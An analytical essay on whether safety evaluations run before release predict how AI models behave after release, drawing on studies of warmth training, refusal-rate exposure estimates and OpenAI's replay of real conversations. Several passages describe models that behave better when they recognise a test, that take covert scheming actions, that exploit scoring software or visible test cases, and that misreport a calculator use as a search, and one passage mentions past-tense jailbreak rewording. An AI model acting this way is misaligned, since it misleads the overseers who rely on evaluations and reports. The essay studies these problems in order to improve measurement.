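A model can also predict defects well without saving money. In *Exploring the relationship between performance metrics and cost saving potential*, Tunkel and Herbold (2021) found no stable relationship between 20 measures of prediction performance and potential savings. They attribute this to a few very large files, which account for most of the inspection cost but count the same as small files in ordinary accuracy measures. Even their best model could save money in only 63% of cases. They estimated inspection cost from lines of code, so actual savings could be higher or lower.

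Liu and colleagues found that when they accounted for inspection effort, a simple baseline matched or outperformed most of the published models they tested. A developer of a checkability score could likewise compare it with a simple rule, such as auditing the longest records first.

Record length would be a risky substitute for audit time. An agent's record gets a higher checkability score if it lists every action and links each claim to evidence, both of which make it longer. If the links let auditors finish sooner, a study that estimated effort from length would wrongly count them as extra work.

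## Do scores from before release predict behaviour after release?

Developers test a model before release mainly to find out how it will behave afterwards, when people use it in ways that no tester planned. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone "does not reliably predict real-world behaviour". More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, so policymakers are likely to treat this conclusion as settled. It is probably right, but the two studies the report gives as examples support it only weakly, because neither measured how models behaved in ordinary use.

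### Warm models and medical calls

One example is an experiment on friendliness. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five language models on the result, then compared each warm model with its original on questions that have verifiable answers. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, gives these results:

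| Questions | Increase in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 points |

Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. The study's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which Bengio and colleagues repeat, but the averages reach 10 only when the question includes something extra, such as sadness or a false belief. The study's researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, so warmth is a more likely cause than retraining in general.

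The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a school maths benchmark and AdvBench, which tests refusal of harmful requests. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Bengio and colleagues take these similar scores to imply that some harms surface only during deployment. But Ibrahim and colleagues found the errors with benchmarks before anyone had deployed the warm models, and a developer who ran TruthfulQA as well as MMLU could have found them too. The experiment is good evidence that a few benchmarks can miss a serious change in behaviour, which is a problem of content validity. It can't show whether TruthfulQA scores predict how often a model misleads real users.

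The other example is *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, a 2025 medical study by Meenesh Bhimani, the chief medical officer of Hippocratic AI, and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues write that, in this study, models with strong benchmark performance gave unsafe or ambiguous answers "across more than 300,000 real interactions". For the study, 6,234 American clinicians, nearly all of them nurses, evaluated more than 307,000 calls with the company's AI agent, which handles patient education, follow-ups and administrative support. Nurses reviewed any errors the clinicians flagged and passed some to doctors.

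The share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% in the earliest version to 99.38% in the fourth. The share that could cause severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10% before falling to 0.00%, so a version with better overall accuracy can still make severe errors more often. If 75,000 of the calls tested the latest version and none contained a severe error, the true rate could still be as high as one in 25,000, which would mean 74 severe errors in 1.85 million calls.

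Hippocratic AI describes the study's interactions as "test calls" by clinicians it had hired, so they were not real interactions in the usual sense. The company's press release counts more than 1.85 million patient calls separately. The study's abstract gives no benchmark scores to compare with the error rates. To find out whether the test calls predict behaviour after release, the company could have clinicians review a random sample of patient calls by the same rules. The company reports that patients' satisfaction rose from 8.72 to 8.95 out of 10, but a warmer agent might please patients while giving them worse advice.

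*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) lists 28 cases in which systems did well on tests but were less useful or more harmful in practice. One is a widely used hospital program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had strong results in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases and gave false alarms for 18% of patients. The validation results clearly failed to predict how the program would perform in use, although it is not a chat model and was not the subject of a safety benchmark. Mondal and Bhardwaj chose their cases to illustrate the gap between tests and use, so the list can't show how often such gaps occur.

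### From a failure rate to an exposure estimate

Even an accurate refusal rate doesn't tell a company how many harmful answers its users will get, because that also depends on how often they ask for them. Yu and colleagues propose combining the two:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence,

where prevalence is the share of real requests that fall into a category of harm. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, using refusal rates from AIR-Bench 2024 and prevalences from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The last two columns below convert their results, and a recalculation from the same inputs, into harmful answers per million requests.

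| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Published estimate | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | about 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | about 70 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 11,500 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 1,200 | 9,014 |

The numbers in the last two rows are inconsistent. Swapping the two prevalences fixes this and gives 11,504 for violence and 1,201 for sexual content. Yu and colleagues either printed the prevalences in the wrong rows or swapped them in the calculation.

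This matters for deciding which problem to fix first. Requests about violence lead to the largest number of harmful answers if the printed prevalences are in the wrong rows, but requests about sexual content do if the calculation is wrong. A calculation error seems more likely, since it would be surprising if 6% of chat requests concerned violence and extremism. With the calculation corrected, the estimate for violence is about 22 times the one for hate, not about 164 times as the published figures imply.

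Yu and colleagues' main point holds either way. All four refusal rates are above 80%, but the largest estimate is at least 800 times the smallest.

The calculation assumes, among other things, that the model refuses real requests in a category as often as it refuses the benchmark's requests. Suppose 90% of real hate requests ask for insulting jokes and 10% ask for extremist leaflets. If a model writes 30% of the jokes and 2% of the leaflets, it complies with 27.2% of real requests. A benchmark with equal numbers of each would give a compliance rate of 16%, so the estimate would be too low by about 40%.

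The benchmark and the prevalence data must also define the category the same way. If WildChat's sexual content includes love scenes for novels, which a model may have no reason to refuse, multiplying by the category's prevalence overstates the number of harmful answers.

The product's users must also resemble WildChat's users and keep asking for the same things after release. People looking for help with fraud may move to whichever model provides it, which would make such requests more prevalent for models with low refusal rates. Users can also try again when their requests fail.

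Finally, the result is an estimate of exposure rather than harm, so the company still needs a severity scale.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with records of its users' conversations can avoid some of these assumptions. In OpenAI's paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers take past conversations between users and an older model, have the new model write replies to them, and count how often it misbehaves. After release, they apply the same measurement to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the study covered four GPT-5-series models and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

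The researchers analysed three of the models retrospectively, after release, but for GPT-5.4 they registered their predictions before seeing the outcomes. The GPT-5.4 analysis is therefore prospective, although it tests a simulation rather than a conventional safety score. The closest thing to a conventional score in the study is a baseline of challenging prompts, which are difficult cases from earlier traffic.

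*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. The baseline of challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. This difference is plausible because challenging prompts show how a model handles hard cases, whereas the overall rate of misbehaviour depends mostly on ordinary requests. The result is also the most direct evidence here that a developer can improve its results on hard cases without knowing whether users will see more or less misbehaviour.

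The evidence that the simulation predicts the size of a change is weaker. For the same kinds of misbehaviour, its error was smaller than that of the challenging prompts in all 4 comparisons. In 8 of 11 comparisons, its error was also smaller than that from assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. If each comparison were a coin toss, results at least this good would occur about 6% of the time for the first set and 11% for the second.

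The second comparison also favours the simulation. It includes only rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so the assumption of no change must be wrong by at least that much. A developer can't select rates this way before release, because it doesn't yet know which ones will change. A comparison that included every kind of misbehaviour would be more useful, since the assumption of no change is very accurate when little has changed.

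#### How large the errors are

*OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), a summary of the work on the blog The Daily Pac, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 cases in 100,000 conversations, a typical estimate would be about 15 or 7. The largest errors were about a factor of 10, so the estimate could be as high as 100 or as low as 1.

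How much an error in the estimate matters depends on the decision. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1.5 is still good enough to distinguish a problem that occurs in 1 in 100 conversations from one that occurs in 1 in 10,000. But suppose a company will release a model only if a certain kind of deception occurs in fewer than 20 conversations per 100,000, and the simulation gives 15. If that estimate is too low by a factor of 1.5, the true rate is 22.5 per 100,000, which is above the limit. If it is too low by a factor of 10, the true rate is 150.

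The simulation can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for. According to The Daily Pac, GPT-5.1 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search, and an automated audit of the simulated replies would have caught this before release. The claim came after OpenAI had released the model, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction registered beforehand.

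Good predictions would not show that the measurement is valid. If a judge counts apologies as refusals, it will make the same mistake before and after release, and the two refusal rates may agree closely. Human reviewers need to check some of the real conversations independently, including some that the judge labelled harmless, to find the failures it missed.

#### Rare events and longer conversations

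Outsiders don't have OpenAI's traffic, so OpenAI also tried the method with public data. Researchers sampled about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply. An LLM judge checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the results with rates from at least about 200,000 conversations in each model's real traffic. Other groups could generate and judge replies this way for any model they can access, but only the developer can supply the rates from real traffic.

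A sample of 100,000 conversations can miss rare problems. OpenAI notes that a problem has to occur in about 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size. This follows from the rule that if a problem never appears in n conversations, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a million, there is about a 90% chance that the sample will contain no examples, even though the model would give that advice about 100 times in 100 million conversations.

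Problems that appear in the sample may be too rare to measure precisely. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a sample of 100,000 would usually contain between 4 and 17 cases by chance. An estimate could therefore be wrong by a factor of 1.5 or more, even if the replayed conversations were perfectly realistic.

Replaying only the final reply also misses harm that develops gradually. Suppose a new model is warmer than the old one and slowly encourages a lonely user to believe that his neighbours are spying on him. In the replay, the user's messages respond to the old model, and the new model writes only the last reply, so the replay doesn't show where the new model would have taken the conversation. A simulated user could continue the conversation, but then the prediction would also depend on how realistically that user behaves.

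### Models that recognise a test

Realistic conversations also give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI states that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend, for example by not deceiving the people it works for. OpenAI cites work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3.

A model's score can improve greatly because it has become better at recognising tests, even if its behaviour in real use hasn't changed. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations that it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, it will misbehave in 8% of all tests. If further training raises its recognition rate to 95%, it will misbehave in only 0.5%. The measured rate has fallen sixteenfold, but users still see misbehaviour in 10% of real situations.

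OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming, meaning the pursuit of hidden goals, before they acted. It reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. It also warns that rare but serious failures remained and that the models may have become better at recognising evaluations. The training might have made the models both more honest and better at spotting tests, in which case the true improvement would be smaller than the reported one.

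Researchers can try to separate these effects by suppressing a model's recognition of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misaligned behaviour reportedly rose from 0% to about 8% when researchers altered its internal activity to suppress that recognition. This is strong evidence that the 0% was misleading. The 8% is less useful for predicting behaviour after release, because the alteration could also have affected other behaviour and the test situations were not a sample of what users ask.

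OpenAI's simulation makes the test resemble ordinary use instead of altering the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in the simulation as in real traffic, and much more often in traditional evaluations. These similar rates don't establish The Decoder's claim that the model doesn't realise it is being tested, because a model may sometimes suspect a test during a real conversation too. But suspicion should distort the prediction less when it is equally common before and after release.

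### Training on the metric

A score can also lose its predictive value when developers use it to choose or train models. Choosing the model with the highest score exaggerates its performance, even when nobody cheats. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would refuse 90% of harmful requests in the long run. It tests each version on 200 requests and releases the highest scorer. If chance affects each version independently, the released version will have scored about 94% on average, but it will still refuse only 90% of harmful requests after release. The company could avoid this error by testing the chosen version again on new requests.

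Training on the test requests can inflate a score much further. New requests help here too, provided they aren't close copies of the old ones. They are less useful if a model exploits the scoring rule. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a report from METR in which frontier models exploited the evaluation software or visible test cases instead of completing the intended task. It treats these as examples under particular conditions rather than estimates of how often models do this. Still, a developer who rewards high scores without reading transcripts could easily reward such exploits.

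### Saturated scores

A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart reliably. *EvalSafetyGap* describes a 2026 study of 60 widely used benchmarks, in which 29 had high or very high saturation. The rate was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old, so using newer benchmarks only partly avoids the problem.

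Safety benchmarks can saturate while important differences between models remain, and this may have happened with three of the datasets in HELM Safety. Suppose model A complies with one harmful request in 1,000 and model B with one in 10,000. On a test of 200 requests, A has an 82% chance of a perfect score and B has a 98% chance, so both will usually get 100%. But if users make a million harmful requests of each model, A will comply about 1,000 times and B about 100 times.

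The usual response is to write harder items. This restores differences between the scores, but the OpenAI study is a reason to check whether those differences still predict behaviour after release. A set of very difficult jailbreaks might separate A from B, or it might put them in the wrong order for ordinary requests. A larger random sample of realistic requests would give a better estimate of everyday failures. The harder items would still help estimate what a determined attacker could achieve.

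### New users and new tools

A model's failure rate can change after release even if the model stays the same. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rewording a harmful request in the past tense could get around a model's safety training. If such a trick spreads online, last month's refusal rate may no longer describe how the model responds to the people most likely to misuse it. Repeating a replay with recent conversations would show the change, but only after people had started using the trick.

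Testers also often use a different version of the product from the one users see. Many tests send requests through an API, a connection for other software, while most people use a website or app that may have its own instructions and search functions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that the means of access and the availability of search both affected models' output. It argues that organisations relying on one means of access can't know whether the system people use is equally accurate or applies safety mechanisms consistently. This problem is easier to fix than most because testers can run some requests through the actual product.

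Tool use is harder to reproduce because an agent's next action depends on what a web search or program returns. A replay can't safely let a new agent send real emails or delete real files, so the researchers have to simulate the results. Suppose a real payroll system asks for confirmation before deleting records, but the simulated one deletes them immediately. The simulation may predict harmful deletions that the confirmation would have prevented. It may also miss a problem that appears only at that step, such as an agent confirming every request without reading it. The OpenAI researchers say that making simulated tool results realistic is a central challenge for improving their predictions.

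This limits how far their results apply to agents. A factor of 1.5 may be a reasonable guide to the typical error for similar models and traffic. Assuming the same error for an agent with a new tool would be risky, since the old conversations can't show how people will use that tool or what it will do.

### Models that nobody releases

Sometimes a test result prevents the outcome it was meant to predict. Suppose a company cancels a model's release because the model did not reliably stay within the limits its developers set in internal tests. If the company had released it, users might have suffered serious harm, or the model might have behaved better than the tests suggested. Without a release, there is no record of ordinary use to show which would have happened.

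A company shouldn't release a model it considers dangerous just to validate a test. But without outcomes for the withheld models, it's hard to judge the tests from public evidence. In the invented example in the table below, two companies each test 100 models and withhold 20.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Models withheld | 20 | 20 |
| Withheld models that would have caused serious harm | 15 | 1 |
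| Models released | 80 | 80 |
| Released models that cause serious harm | 5 | 5 |

Company A's test is very useful. Of the models it stopped, 75% would have caused serious harm, compared with about 6% of those it allowed. Company B's test is no better than stopping models at random. Yet for both companies, the public sees that 5 of the 80 released models caused harm. Critics could cite those five to argue that A's test doesn't work, and B could cite the other 75 to argue that its own test does.

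Correcting for range restriction would not settle whether scores from before release predict behaviour after release, because the correction assumes that the withheld models would have shown the same relationship between scores and behaviour as the released ones.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes a similar problem with routine updates to AI products. Before a company relies on test scores, it may A/B test every update, giving the old version to some users and the new version to others, to check whether the scores predict the results. Once it starts releasing high-scoring updates without A/B tests, it no longer collects the results that would show whether the scores had become less accurate. In the paper's example, apparent improvements to a customer support agent gradually stop helping it resolve customers' problems, but the company might see no change in the A/B tests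 it still runs.

The paper's remedy is to A/B test a random sample of the approved updates anyway. If necessary, the company can also test a random sample of the rejected ones. Random selection matters because testing only the most promising updates would give the company too favourable a picture of the rest.

This procedure is sensible for a support agent, where a bad update may waste a few customers' time, but much less suitable for a model that might break into other companies' systems. A developer could still test such a model by giving it realistic tasks in a copy of those systems, with simulated users and no outside access. Independent investigators could then judge its actions without knowing its earlier test results. That would be a better check on the original tests than leaving the model unused, but the model might recognise the copy as another test.
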